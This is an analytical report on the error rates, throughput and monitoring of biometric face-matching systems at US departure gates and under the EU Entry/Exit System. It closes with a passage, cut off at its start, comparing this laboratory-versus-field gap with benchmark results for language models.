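Most people overestimate how well they can match faces, because they easily recognise friends and relatives even in bad photographs. Matching two pictures of a stranger is much harder. The recent experiments described below tested members of the public, so the figures for passport officers come from an older study.

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers who assessed passport applications at the Sydney passport office. As each student came to an officer's desk, a laptop showed a photograph for up to ten seconds. About half the photographs showed the student, and the rest showed the most similar-looking person of the same sex in a small group. The officers rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. Their length of service did not predict their accuracy.

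At departure gates in 2019, TVS failed to match about 2% of the people it photographed, compared with 6% for the officers. The officers' false match rate of 14% is 280 times the rate that the EU allows its central system for faces, but the EU's figure is for random pairs of people, and the researchers picked lookalikes. In other ways the officers' task was easier than a real passport check. The photographs were only a few days old, whereas a passport photograph can be ten years old, and a real impostor can choose from more faces than the 17 available to the researchers.

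Two years later, White and colleagues gave officers and students pairs of photographs to compare. Both groups recognised only about 71% of the pairs that showed the same person, and the officers took much longer than the students but did no better overall. Some officers made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% on tests where guessing would score 50%. White and colleagues suggest that officers do not improve with experience because they rarely find out whether they were right. They recommend choosing staff by their scores on a matching test. CBP could choose its own officers this way, but airlines hire the gate agents.

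In another older experiment, described in *A grey area* (2019), experienced cashiers accepted about 35% of identity cards showing someone else, even with a financial reward for accuracy. Fysh and Bindemann, in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), cite evidence that people miss more impostors late in a long session and under time pressure, which gate agents face on every flight.

If agents at the example flight's gate were as strict as the Sydney officers, they would wrongly reject about five of the 91 passengers whom TVS did not confirm. Airlines would be very unlikely to tolerate that on every flight, so agents are probably more lenient than the officers were and more likely to accept an impostor.

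### When people see the machine's answer

Some systems show the software's answer to a person who makes the final decision. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested this arrangement with 129 Americans recruited online. Each participant judged 78 pairs of faces, half of them genuine matches. Each pair stayed on screen for two, five or ten seconds. The participant gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, and then gave a final one. The system was wrong on six pairs, and the researchers told participants its true accuracy, 92.3%.

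The participants' first answers were right 65.3% of the time and their final answers 78.9%. The system helped most with pairs shown for only two seconds. But a participant who always copied the system would have scored 92.3%, so people with its help made almost three times as many errors as the system did alone.

Participants could not tell when to trust the system. The table shows how often they changed their answer to agree with it, as a share of all first answers given at each level of confidence.

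| Confidence in the first answer | Switched when the system was right | Switched when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 30% | 33% |
| Probably | 16% | 15% |
| Definitely | 7% | 7% |

People switched to a wrong answer about as often as to a right one. On the six pairs that the system got wrong, they gave up a correct answer in 138 of 774 trials. Time pressure made them change their answers more often overall, but did not significantly increase how often they accepted the system's errors. The experiment included only two system errors at each speed, so it could easily have missed such an effect.

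The experiment differs from a border check in several ways. The participants were untrained, and the photographs disappeared before they answered. Half the pairs were mismatches, whereas impostors at a gate are rare. The researchers also chose difficult pairs, because an earlier version with an easier test had shown the same pattern but the result was not statistically significant.

However, other recent experiments support the main result. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), people helped by the system did worse on average than the system alone, however much they trusted automation, but a skilled subgroup did better than the system. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) found that the software helps people spot mismatches when these are rare, as at a border, but can also bias their judgements. It describes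 earlier work in which people rated two faces as more alike after the software had declared a match.

In the Federal Register, DHS cites studies as evidence that people and technology together serve CBP's mission best. People and software can do better together than either does alone, but Hua and colleagues note that this has happened when researchers statistically combined their independent judgements. A gate agent who already knows that the match has failed is not judging independently.

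*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) suggests showing people the software's answer only after they have made their own decision. Hua and colleagues used that order, and their participants still performed much worse than the system. The paper also suggests referring only uncertain cases to a person, meaning pairs that score close to the threshold. Border gates already refer the passengers they reject, but they let through those who barely pass, and an impostor the software wrongly accepts is likely to be in that group.

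### Travellers who are new to the camera or decline it

Passengers also affect whether the system gets a usable picture. Some look down instead of into the lens. CBP asks travellers at departure gates to remove hats and glasses and lower face masks, but leaves enforcement to airlines.

US citizens may refuse the photograph and ask the agent to check their passport instead. Other travellers do not have this right, although CBP may make individual exceptions on religious grounds. Refusals by citizens cannot explain why a fifth of travellers were not captured in 2019, because the capture rate counted only foreign nationals. Refusals could still bias match rates for citizens if those who refuse differ from those who accept.

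The number of travellers who refuse face recognition depends partly on whether they know they can. In September 2019 GAO's staff found no privacy signs at a Las Vegas gate that had used the technology for about two months, because the signs were still in storage. Gambler (2022), in *Facial Recognition Technology*, told Congress that GAO had also called CBP's information line five times and found that either the line did not work or the operator did not know where CBP was using the technology. CBP has since updated its signs and trained its call centre staff. Some citizens have complained that after declining they faced secondary inspection or were told they could not board, which would discourage others from refusing.

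### Will familiarity raise the capture rate?

After the 2019 test, CBP told GAO that it planned no further action on the capture rate. Officials expected the rate to rise gradually as airlines trained more staff and as passengers learned, for example, to look straight at the camera. GAO replied that familiarity would not help if airlines kept boarding people manually or if their cameras took pictures too poor to match. It recommended a plan to find out why cameras took poor pictures and to reduce manual boarding.

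GAO had the stronger argument. Most passengers on most of the flights its staff watched already matched within two attempts, so they had little to learn. To reach the 97% target on the example flight, the cameras would have had to photograph 71 of the 84 passengers who were not photographed. Practice could not have achieved that if broken cameras or agents' decisions were the reason for more than 13 of the 84. Many foreign visitors also leave the United States too rarely to get much practice.

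CBP has since weakened its own case. Its 2025 rule defends face recognition partly by arguing that most travellers already know how to have their picture taken. If so, passengers' growing familiarity can do little to improve performance. Staff may improve with training, but they could also learn from experience which passengers are quicker to board with a manual check.

CBP accepted GAO's recommendation and then removed the target. It explained that it had written the target in 2017, when it thought it might run the cameras itself. In November 2022, DHS approved the new requirements, which contain no capture rate. GAO closed the recommendation as "not implemented".

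CBP is also trying to ask less of travellers. Kimery (2026), in *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals*, reports that the agency wants cameras that photograph people as they walk, for use in Global Entry, its programme for pre-approved travellers. These travellers now have to stop and line themselves up with a portal. With the new cameras they would have less to get wrong, but the software would have to cope with faces at more angles and in less even light.

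## Time per traveller and queues at Europe's borders

A system with a high match rate can still have low throughput, the number of travellers a checkpoint can process in an hour. A gate that never made a matching error but took three minutes per person would let through only 20 people an hour. The volunteer tests in Maryland set a limit of ten seconds on average, but the volunteers faced no border officer. At a real border, an officer also examines the passport and may ask about the traveller's plans. Since October 2025, many visitors to Europe have had to give fingerprints as well.

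### How a few seconds become an hour's wait

Errors lower throughput because someone has to deal with each failure:

mean handling time = normal time + probability of failure × fallback time

The fallback time is the extra time the officer spends on a traveller after a failed check. Suppose a normal check takes 50 seconds, 5% of checks fail, and each failure adds 100 seconds. The mean time per traveller is 50 + 0.05 × 100 = 55 seconds. Ten booths have 36,000 seconds between them in an hour, so they can serve 654 travellers.

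The table shows what happens at these ten booths when 600 people an hour arrive and only the failure rate changes. The waits come from Erlang's standard queueing formula, which assumes that people arrive at random, one line feeds all the booths and handling times vary widely.

| Checks that fail | Mean handling time | Capacity per hour | Average wait in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 seconds | 720 | 15 seconds |
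| 5% | 55 seconds | 654 | 47 seconds |
| 7% | 57 seconds | 631 | 1.6 minutes |
| 9% | 59 seconds | 610 | 5.5 minutes |
| 10% | 60 seconds | 600 | grows without limit |

An increase from 5% to 9% adds four seconds to the mean handling time and makes the average wait seven times as long. At a mean of 59 seconds, officers are busy 98% of the time, so they have almost no spare time to clear the queue after a large group arrives.

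A queue grows for as long as arrivals exceed capacity. *Review of Schengen Entry-Exit System urgently needed to avoid systemic disruptions* (2025), a statement by ACI EUROPE, the trade body for European airports, put the increase in processing times under the Entry/Exit System (EES) at up to 70%. At the full 70%, a processing time of 55 seconds rises to 93.5, and ten booths serve 385 people an hour. If 600 people an hour arrive for two hours, the officers serve 770 of the 1,200 and leave 430 in line. The last of them waits 430/385 hours, or about 67 minutes. Even if arrivals then fall to 200 an hour, the line takes more than two hours to clear.

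At 93.5 seconds per traveller, the airport would need 16 booths to keep up with 600 arrivals an hour. It would also need six more officers and a hall with room for the booths.

### What the pilots predicted

European authorities had measured the extra time ten years before the launch. eu-LISA's *Smart Borders Pilot* (2015) describes trials in which about 58,000 travellers volunteered to test equipment at 18 border crossing points in 12 countries. Scanning four fingerprints took 17 seconds on average at airports, 20 at seaports and 21 at land borders. Scanning ten took almost three times as long. Taking a live picture of the face added 5.5 seconds, and comparing it with the passport added less than one second.

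Even in the best result, face verification failed for 7% of travellers, slightly worse than the 5% at Germany's early e-gates. Self-service kiosks, where travellers scan their own passport, face and fingers before they see an officer, saved up to 35 seconds at the booth. Border guards reported that travellers almost always needed help the first time.

The 2015 trials did not test the full process of storing a traveller's data on entry and matching the traveller on exit, because that would have needed its own legal basis. German authorities partly filled this gap by connecting a simulated EES to the existing border checks at Frankfurt airport. The *Smart Borders Pilotbericht* (2017), by the German federal police (Bundespolizei) and two other agencies, reports that a first registration with four fingerprints raised the time at the booth from 34 to 89 seconds for visitors who did not need a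 visa. Many travellers at that terminal were American, and they tend to pass faster than other visa-free visitors, so the increase elsewhere could be larger. The officers also spent less time questioning travellers about their stay.

A second German pilot, from December 2016 to May 2017, put four kiosks in front of the booths. They cut the officer's time per visitor by more than half, to under a minute. Travellers did not get through the border faster, because they spent the time officers saved at the kiosk, mostly answering on-screen questions. The German agencies recommended installing kiosks before the EES started and warned that travellers might need help from extra staff.

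These forecasts of handling time held up well. On the day the EES became fully operational, the European Commission put the average registration at 70 seconds with the system at full capacity (*Commission welcomes the fully operational Entry/Exit System*, reproduced by PubAffairs Bruxelles). A Croatian police official gave 60 to 70 seconds for a land border. *European border queues lengthen as ees flexibility rules expire* (Corry, 2026) reports roughly 90 seconds, up from a historical average of 20. The German result of 89 seconds is at the upper end of this range, though the figures may not all cover the same steps.

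| Time per traveller | People ten booths can serve in an hour |
|---|---|
| 34 seconds (Frankfurt before the EES) | 1,058 |
| 70 seconds (Commission, April 2026) | 514 |
| 89 seconds (Frankfurt pilot, first registration) | 404 |

The pilots had therefore shown that the new checks could cut a border hall's capacity by half or more unless airports added kiosks or officers to compensate. Many airports had done neither when the EES started.

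### From a tenth of crossings to all of them

The EES began operating on 12 October 2025 in the Schengen area, the 29 European countries that share an external border. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/1534* (2025) allowed countries to phase it in over 180 days. Each had to register at least 10% of its estimated crossings by the 30th day, 35% by the 90th (9 January 2026), 50% by the 150th (10 March) and all of them by the 170th. Recording fingerprints and faces was optional for the first 60 days.

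Airports and airlines published the longest waits at each stage. In February, IATA (2026), the international airline association, and the European trade bodies forecast waits of four hours or more for the summer. The day before the 100% stage, A4E, Europe's largest airline association, published *Disruption risks mounting with full Schengen Entry-Exit System rollout* (2026). On 10 April, the first day of full operation, A4E's *Entry Exit System disruptions on first day of full operations* (2026) described a flight to Britain that was missing 51 passengers. By 1 July, when ACI EUROPE published its *Open Letter to President of The European Commission* (2026), some passengers had queued outside terminal buildings because the border halls could not hold them.

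| Date of the statement | Minimum share each country had to register | Longest waits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 10% | 3 hours | ACI EUROPE |
| February 2026 | 35% | 2 hours | IATA |
| 30 March 2026 | 50% | 2 hours, more at some airports | A4E |
| 10 April 2026 | 100% | 2 to 3 hours | A4E |
| 1 July 2026 | 100% | 5 hours | ACI EUROPE |

These are peak waits at the worst airports, chosen by organisations that wanted the rules relaxed. They also do not isolate the effect of registering more people. The longest wait was shorter in February than in December, although the share of travellers who had to be registered had more than tripled. By February, holiday traffic had ended and the airport with the worst queues had switched the system off. Biometric Update's *EES rollout is a ‘mess,’ say experts* (2026) reports that Lisbon went back to stamping passports for three months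 after passengers faced seven-hour delays.

The claim of 70% longer processing dates from the stage when countries had to register 10% of visitors. At the speeds measured in the pilot, an airport that registered one visitor in ten at 89 seconds and checked the rest in 34 would average 39.5 seconds per visitor, only 16% longer than with no registration. To reach 70%, it would have to register about 43% of its visitors. Some airports may have done this, because the 10% applied to a whole country, which could meet it by registering most visitors at a few airports. Otherwise something besides registration was slowing the checks, and ACI EUROPE did report regular outages.

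The system had recorded more than 52 million entries and exits by 10 April, according to the Commission. CDE Almería's *El Sistema de Entrada y Salida está en pleno funcionamiento*, from a Spanish university's EU information centre, gives a later total of more than 145 million.

### Switching the checks off

The 2025 regulation let border authorities suspend the EES at a crossing point when waits became excessive. In a full suspension, they recorded nothing in the system. In a partial one, they still scanned passports and logged the crossing but did not collect fingerprints or facial images. Full suspension was allowed only until the phased start ended on 9 April, while partial suspension could continue for another 90 days.

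Authorities used these powers heavily. A4E reported in March that they were suspending checks at most airports during travel peaks. The day after the full launch, Lisbon, Porto and Faro airports stopped collecting biometrics in the morning and resumed in the afternoon, according to Biometric Update's *EES rollout triggers delays, biometric suspensions at EU airports*. Croatia's interior ministry said a suspension could last six hours at most. Greek officials announced an exemption for British tourists, but the foreign ministry then said it knew of no exemption for any nationality.

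The regulation extended the 90 days by 60 if fewer than 80% of the files created during the phased start contained biometric data. Authorities kept the power to suspend biometric collection until 6 September, 150 days after the phased start ended, so more than a fifth of the files probably had no fingerprints or facial image. Travellers with such files have to give biometrics on a later visit, so a suspension shortens queues partly by moving the work to later visits.

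*No more opt-outs for airport queues* (Corry, 2026) reported in August that nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, had asked for a further extension and that Frontex had ruled it out. When the power lapsed, Prague reported waits of up to 150 minutes and Paris Charles de Gaulle 41 minutes. At Dover, where French police check passengers before they board ferries, biometric checks had still not begun on 7 September (Rowland, 2026, *EES border checks tighten (in theory) today*).

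### Enrolling the same traveller again

Queues should shorten as more visitors return, because the first registration takes longest and the record lasts three years. For this reason, Uku Särekanno, the deputy head of Frontex, expected the situation to stabilise within one or two years. But Biometric Update's *Frontex warns EES border queues could persist for another two years* also reports that many border points have been taking travellers' biometrics again at every entry since April.

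Suppose a first registration takes 89 seconds, as at Frankfurt, and assume a returning visitor needs only 45. If half the visitors are returning, the mean is 67 seconds and ten booths serve 537 people an hour. If officers enrol everybody again, the booths serve 404, however many visitors are already in the database. Särekanno's forecast holds only if officers stop re-enrolling returning visitors. Some repeat enrolments may be necessary, for example when an earlier suspension left a file without biometrics, but nobody has published how many.

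### Which delays come from biometric errors

Few of the causes that airports and airlines give for the queues are matching errors. In December 2025 ACI EUROPE named system outages, missing or badly configured kiosks, e-gates that could not process EES travellers, the lack of an effective registration app, and too few border guards.

*Inside the EU's New Border System That Answers to No One* (Maynard, 2026) reports that the Parafe e-gates at the two main Paris airports malfunctioned under EES rules for the first several months. The gates rely on face recognition, while an EES registration may also need fingerprints. French police reopened them in late May to some British and American residents of France, and access for short-stay visitors still varied between airports in September. The Connexion's *EES*, from July, also mentions technical problems with the French kiosks. Travellers elsewhere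 complained about passport scanners, which they have to use before any camera or fingerprint reader.

In April, only 34 of 156 passengers boarded a flight from Milan Linate to Manchester. One passenger who missed it described two officers working with one biometric machine while about 16 other machines were closed. This is one person's account, but it suggests that passengers missed the flight because of staffing or a decision not to open the machines, rather than because of software.

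The handling-time formula gives a rough estimate of how much time biometric errors could add. Suppose the normal time is the Commission's 70 seconds, 7% of face checks fail, as in the best result of the 2015 trials, and an officer needs 60 seconds to resolve each failure. The mean then rises to 74.2 seconds, and ten booths serve 485 people an hour instead of 514. Registration had already cut the number from 1,058 to 514. Most of the lost capacity therefore comes from checks that work as intended, and perfect matching software would recover little of it.

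This estimate could be too low, because more than 7% of face checks may fail at some crossings and fingerprints can fail as well. But the 70 seconds may already include repeated scans. Biometric Update's *EES records 66M border crossings in first six months despite rollout friction* reports that the Commission's review of the first months called for better-quality biometrics as well as shorter processing times, so poor captures are common enough to concern the Commission. In a hall already close to capacity, even four seconds can matter a great deal.

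Pre-registration would move some of the work out of the hall. Frontex has built an app, Travel to Europe, that lets visitors submit some of their data before they travel. In March 2026 only Sweden and Portugal were using it.

### The Commission and the airports disagree

Throughout 2026 the Commission maintained that the EES works. Its spring review said the system was operating efficiently and bringing visible security benefits, such as catching impostors. In June a spokesperson told the *Financial Times* that long waits mostly had older causes, such as many flights landing at the same time. Biometric Update's *EES faces fresh political pressure despite security gains* reports that Magnus Brunner, the commissioner responsible for borders, blamed too few staff and inadequate airport infrastructure. *NO suspension of new EES immigration rules despite queue complaints* (Corry, 2026) describes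 the EU's refusal to suspend the system. EU officials spoke of 20 "difficult spots"; Europe has at least 1,500 border crossing points.

Airports and airlines agree that staff shortages contribute to the queues, and they also blame unreliable central and national software. They object that the rollout should have allowed for flight schedules, which are known a year ahead.

The two explanations are compatible, because a queue depends on both how many people arrive and how long each check takes. At 34 seconds per person, ten booths can process a peak of 1,000 arrivals in an hour. At 70 seconds, 486 of those people are still waiting when the hour ends. Flights were bunched before the EES existed, but that queue formed only once the check took longer. A government that had doubled its staffed booths would have avoided the queue despite the slower check.

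Maynard cites *Financial Times* and Qsensor data showing that the average wait at Frankfurt doubled in the year to July, from 60 to 120 minutes. Peak waits rose from 80 to 120 minutes at Amsterdam and from 31 to 60 at Munich. These figures support the airports' point that bunched flights alone cannot explain the increase, since flights were also bunched in July 2025. More passengers or fewer officers could explain part of it, and the data do not separate their effects from those of the EES. The data may also understate the effect of full checks, because authorities could still suspend biometrics this July.

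In October, European airlines and airports proposed six changes, including simpler biometric checks and more enrolment before travel (Liang, 2026, *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks*). In early December, the travel industry was still calling the waits "unacceptable" (Cudahy, 2026, *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says*).

### Error rates that the EU does not publish

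None of the official statistics show how often the biometric checks fail. eu-LISA's *EES quarterly report Q1 2026* (2026) covers refusals of entry, revoked and extended stays, and exemptions from fingerprinting. These are all the categories the law requires except overstays, which eu-LISA left out, along with the breakdown by crossing point, because the phased start had made those data incomplete.

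eu-LISA has to measure matching accuracy every month against the EU's targets, but its quarterly reports give no false match or false non-match rate for faces or fingerprints. Nor do they give the error rates for searches of the whole database, the share of travellers whom officers could not enrol, or the share whom kiosks and e-gates rejected. There are no official figures for handling times or waits at each crossing point either. Maynard quotes eu-LISA as saying that it publishes only the data sets EU law requires, and notes that outsiders cannot check the figure of 20 difficult spots.

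Refusal figures do not show how many impostors the biometrics caught or how many genuine travellers they wrongly stopped, because the listed grounds for refusal do not include a face or fingerprint that did not match. Countries recorded 19,985 refusals in the first quarter of 2026. The most common reason, in 7,202 cases, was that the traveller had not justified the purpose or conditions of the stay, which an officer could have decided without the EES. False travel documents, visas or residence permits accounted for 200 refusals, and refusing to give biometrics for 17.

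The report lists 978,940 people as exempt from giving fingerprints in the same quarter, either because they were under 12 or because fingerprinting them was physically impossible. They are not failures to enrol, because the law did not require their prints. A failure to enrol would be, for example, an adult with usable fingers whose prints did not scan.

In the first reporting period, from 12 October to 31 December 2025, eu-LISA counted 492,345 exemptions. The total roughly doubled in the second period because countries were registering more crossings, so the increase is not evidence about how well the scanners work. The two periods' exemptions equal 2.8% of the 52 million crossings recorded by 10 April. That share would mostly reflect how many families with young children had travelled, though it could be mistaken for the failure rate of fingerprint scanners. The total may include some real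 failures, if officers recorded people with badly worn fingertips as physically unable to give prints. eu-LISA does not separate these people from the children, so nobody outside the agency and the border authorities can count them.

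## What operators can and cannot measure after deployment

A border agency cannot measure all the error rates of its checks. To tell whether a face check was right, it has to know who the traveller really was, and it usually investigates that only when the check fails.

### Why accepted impostors go unnoticed

When the software rejects a traveller, an officer or gate agent has to look at the passport, and the traveller may complain. When it accepts an impostor, the gate opens, the record shows a match and nobody has a reason to look again.

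Suppose a set of e-gates checks a million travellers, accepts 980,000 and rejects 20,000. Both columns of this invented example fit those totals.

| | Few impostors, all stopped | More impostors, most accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers rejected | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Impostors among the million | 10 | 500 |
| Impostors accepted | 0 | 400 |
| Share of genuine travellers rejected | 2.00% | 1.99% |
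| Share of impostors accepted | 0% | 80% |

The operator can estimate the false non-match rate (FNMR) quite well, because impostors are so rare that almost everyone rejected is genuine. But the operator cannot estimate the share of impostors who get through from the totals. Careful interviews with all 20,000 rejected travellers would find 10 impostors in one case and 100 in the other, but not the 400 who had already passed.

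The number of impostors caught depends on how many tried as well as on how good the check is, so operators cannot use it alone to judge the check. The Department of Homeland Security's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2025), the rule on biometric entry and exit, reports that CBP had identified 2,000 impostors at land ports and airports by October 2023. Critics had pointed out that CBP's annual report counted none at airports in the 2020 fiscal year. The department replied that the number of travellers had fallen by 42% that year. A fall of that size would reduce ten catches to about six, so it explains a zero only if the usual number was already very small.

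### Searching for passengers on the wrong flight

According to GAO, CBP's testers measured false acceptances in the 2019 test of US departure gates by having the Traveler Verification Service (TVS) search for one flight's travellers in the gallery of a previous flight. None of the travellers should have matched, so the testers counted every match as false.

They did this with more than 600,000 travellers over four months, and TVS returned a match for 0.0092% of them:

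600,000 × 0.000092 ≈ 55 false matches

A count of rare, independent events varies by chance by about its own square root, which here is 7.4. A 95% range extends about twice that far on either side, from 41 to 70 false matches, so the true rate was probably between 0.007% and 0.012%. CBP's limit of 0.1% would have allowed 600 false matches, so chance cannot explain why TVS passed.

The range would be wider if the errors came in clusters, for example because one poor stored photograph caused several false matches. With clusters of five, it would run from 22 to 88. How the testers paired the flights also matters, but GAO does not describe it. If some passengers had taken both flights, TVS would have matched them correctly and the test would have counted those matches as errors. If the two flights went to different parts of the world, their passengers would have looked less alike than people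 on the same flight usually do, and the measured rate would be too low.

The 2025 rule gives a newer estimate of 0.02% from CBP's internal analysis, about twice the 2019 figure and outside its range. The department does not give the sample or the method. CBP had changed its algorithm since the test, and the new estimate may include arrivals, where false matches are more common because the gallery can hold everyone expected that day.

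### Impostors who choose a passport

The 2019 figure is the chance that a person with no connection to a flight matches someone on it. The Department of Homeland Security relies on such matches being unlikely when it answers concerns about impostors. It argues that CBP knows whom to expect on a flight and that anyone else would not match the gallery.

But an impostor with a borrowed passport books the ticket in the owner's name, so TVS puts the owner's photographs in the gallery. The impostor will also have looked for a passport whose owner resembles them, perhaps a sister's or a cousin's. The cross-flight test contained such lookalike pairs only by chance. Even leading algorithms almost always accept identical twins, the extreme case, as the same person.

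An agency could measure the risk by sending volunteers through its gates with the passports of people who look like them, but it would need a great many. If the gates stopped all n volunteers, the true acceptance rate p could still be as high as the value at which such a run of successes has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If the agency tested the system with 30 volunteers and it stopped all of them, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 10%. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, the agency would need about 3,000 volunteers, all of them stopped.

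### What the official match rate counts

CBP's official measure for departure gates is the "technical match rate", which the IT Dashboard defines as matched in-scope travellers divided by in-scope travellers "with photo plus usable photo captured". The denominator must be travellers who have both a gallery photograph and a usable live one, because if "plus" meant addition, a gate that matched everybody would score 50%.

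The table compares two hypothetical flights with 420 in-scope passengers, all of whom have a photograph in the gallery.

| | Camera working | Camera broken for most of boarding |
|---|---|---|
| Usable live photographs | 400 | 100 |
| Passengers matched | 388 | 97 |
| Technical match rate | 97% | 97% |
| End-to-end confirmation rate | 92% | 23% |

The formula also cannot distinguish correct matches from wrong ones. If TVS matched a passenger to somebody else on the flight, CBP would not normally know, and would presumably count the match as a success.

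None of the other five measures on the dashboard would identify the broken camera either. One is the share of travellers with no gallery photograph. Two describe the central service, which took an average of 0.34 seconds to match a photograph in October 2024 and was available 99.999% of the time in February 2025, or all but about 24 seconds of the month. A camera that sends no pictures affects neither. The last two count the people processed each month and each year. These totals would fall if cameras broke, but also if fewer people flew. The dashboard marks the yearly target of more than 85 million as met, but the figure it gives is 63.2 million, from July 2023. That figure may cover only part of a year, or CBP may have raised the target later.

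CBP's targets have the same problem with denominators. The 2025 rule lists a requirement that TVS correctly accept at least 97% of "all in-scope travelers", and reports an estimate of at least 98%. In 2019 the cameras photographed only about 80% of in-scope travellers, so even perfect software could not have accepted 97% of in-scope travellers. The 98% estimate almost certainly covers only people who were photographed. In 2019, GAO listed the requirement as 90%, and the dashboard's target is 96%.

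One commenter on the rule estimated the failure rate by subtracting the acceptance rate from 100%. The department objected, quoting NIST, that this naively assumes every traveller was photographed. The objection is sound, but it means that TVS does not confirm a larger share of travellers than the commenter thought.

### Two flights per airport per week

An operator can still detect many failures without ground truth if it checks enough flights. In 2020, five CBP analysts monitored the departure gates. GAO reports that they picked two flights per airport per week at random, reviewed the number of matches and the match rate, and contacted the airline or airport if something looked wrong. This is how they found the camera system that was sending mirror images. CBP also produced weekly reports of match rates, but TVS did not alert anyone when a flight fell below the requirements, although CBP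 officials said it could have.

If a share f of an airport's flights board at a faulty gate, the chance that two random flights include at least one that boarded there is 1 − (1 − f)². The table assumes that the analysts recognise the fault whenever they see it.

| Share of flights at the faulty gate | Chance of finding it within a week | Within four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 10% | 19% | 57% |
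| 25% | 44% | 90% |

The sample was the same size at every airport, so the method worked worst at the largest ones, where each gate handles a small share of the flights. CBP learned from GAO's staff, not from its sampling, about the terminal where bad lighting left a quarter of one flight's travellers unmatched.

CBP officials said that five people could not review every flight by hand, that match rates had been consistently high, and that airlines had their own reasons to avoid delays. The high average was not very reassuring, because a few bad gates hardly change it. An automatic alert would not have needed more analysts. On a flight with 336 passengers photographed and a normal failure rate of 2%, about seven failures would be expected. If failures are independent, an alert set at 16 would go off by chance on fewer than one ordinary flight in 500. A flight like the one GAO saw would have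 84 failures and trigger the alert.

By April 2021, CBP had improved its monitoring and was sending automatic reports to its own staff and to airlines, with passenger counts and match rates for each flight, according to GAO. Its staff also receive notifications when the system goes down or TVS fails to build a gallery. GAO accepted this as meeting its recommendation. CBP kept the weekly sample of two flights per airport as an additional check.

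### The capture target and the 2025 rule

The new reports could show a low capture rate, but CBP has had no minimum acceptable rate since it dropped its 97% goal in 2022. Gambler told Congress that CBP said it dropped the goal because airlines take part voluntarily and it cannot staff every gate.

These are fair reasons for not judging CBP by a result that airlines control, and CBP also needed the airlines' goodwill to recruit more of them. But none of this is a reason to stop publishing the rate. Airlines already tell the government who is on board, so CBP could calculate the rate by dividing the number of in-scope passengers photographed by the number who boarded.

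The 2025 rule did not restore the goal, and airlines may still choose whether to take part. Commenters asked for capture requirements and camera standards. The Department of Homeland Security rejected the criticism behind the request and said its partners already must meet specifications for photographs and equipment.

Under the rule, a non-citizen who refuses a required photograph may violate the terms of their stay, but a record missing because of a technical or operational failure does not count against the traveller. This is fair to travellers, but it means analysts cannot tell from a missing biometric departure record alone whether a person stayed in the country or left without being recorded, for example because a camera was broken.

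The department did set a limit on delays, which are easier to measure. If biometric checks at land borders, or biometric departure checks at seaports, cause significant delays, CBP will suspend the checks until the average processing time is below 125% of the time for a manual check.

### How performance drifts

Drift is a change in a system's performance after it goes into service. A rate measured in 2019 describes the cameras, software and travellers of 2019, and all three have changed. The 2025 rule mentions adjusted thresholds, tests of several suppliers, a better way of choosing gallery photographs, and cameras with several lenses or with software that shows travellers how they are posing. The department presents these as improvements, and most of them probably are. But a lower threshold raises the match rate by accepting weaker matches, and CBP would have to repeat the cross-flight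 test to find out how many more false matches resulted.

The match rate can also change because the mix of travellers changes, even if the equipment stays the same. For example, if the under-14s and over-79s added by the 2025 rule made up 8% of the travellers photographed, and TVS matched 90% of them and 98% of everyone else, the overall rate would fall from 98% to 97.4%, although the system worked as well as before for everyone it already covered. The department says that CBP's internal studies no longer support exempting these ages, but it accepts that a child's photograph becomes less useful over time.

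An operator can tell these causes apart if it keeps the right records.

| Cause | Sign | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer light or a dirty lens | lower scores at one gate | score, gate, camera and time of each attempt |
| New software or threshold | a sudden change at every gate | software version, threshold and date |
| More children, or older stored photographs | lower scores for those travellers everywhere | age of the traveller and of the stored photograph |
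| Cameras off, or staff boarding people by hand | fewer photographs per passenger | number of in-scope passengers who boarded |

Scores give an earlier warning than match rates. Suppose that the scores of genuine travellers follow a bell curve, that 2% of them fall below the threshold, and that a failing lamp then lowers every score by a quarter of a standard deviation. The failure rate rises to 3.6%. On a flight with 336 people photographed, about 12 would fail instead of 7, but about one ordinary flight in 25 would have 12 or more failures by chance. The average score of 336 people normally varies by only about 0.055 standard deviations (1/√336). The drop caused by the lamp is more than four times as large, so it would stand out on the first flight.

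Scores from different algorithms are not comparable, so an operator cannot compare scores from before and after a software change. The operator can instead keep a fixed set of photographs and run every new version on it before switching. Any difference in results must then come from the software. In the United States, such a set would consist mostly of non-citizens, because CBP deletes photographs of citizens within 12 hours.

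Tests before a camera goes live cannot replace these records. According to IT Dashboard, CBP certifies its partners' systems in a test environment before connecting them to the live service. Certification can show that a camera sends pictures in the right format, but the lighting at the gate may change the following month.

Records also limit which groups an operator can compare. CBP found no measurable difference in match rates by age, sex or nationality, using a standard statistical test (chi-squared). It had no data on race, so it used citizenship as a substitute, which could hide racial differences among citizens of the same country.

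None of these records would show directly that more impostors were getting through. An agency could look for some of them later by running any accepted photographs it had kept through better software and having specialists examine the pairs that now score low.

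## Where general-purpose AI models show the same gap and where they differ

A face matcher does one job, while a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can answer questions, write software or describe a picture. An agent is a language model that also controls software tools and works through a task in many steps. Developers publish scores for these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and researchers have begun to measure what happens when people use the models for real work. The causes of the gap between laboratory and field results at the border also apply to these models, but some of them make a model look worse in a study than it is in use.

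### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Benchmarks usually report how often a model is right on a single try, but someone who relies on the model needs the right answer every time, however they phrase the question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question also had three variants that changed a name, the order of the clauses or the layout of a picture, making 544 prompts in total. Every model answered each prompt six times, without tools.

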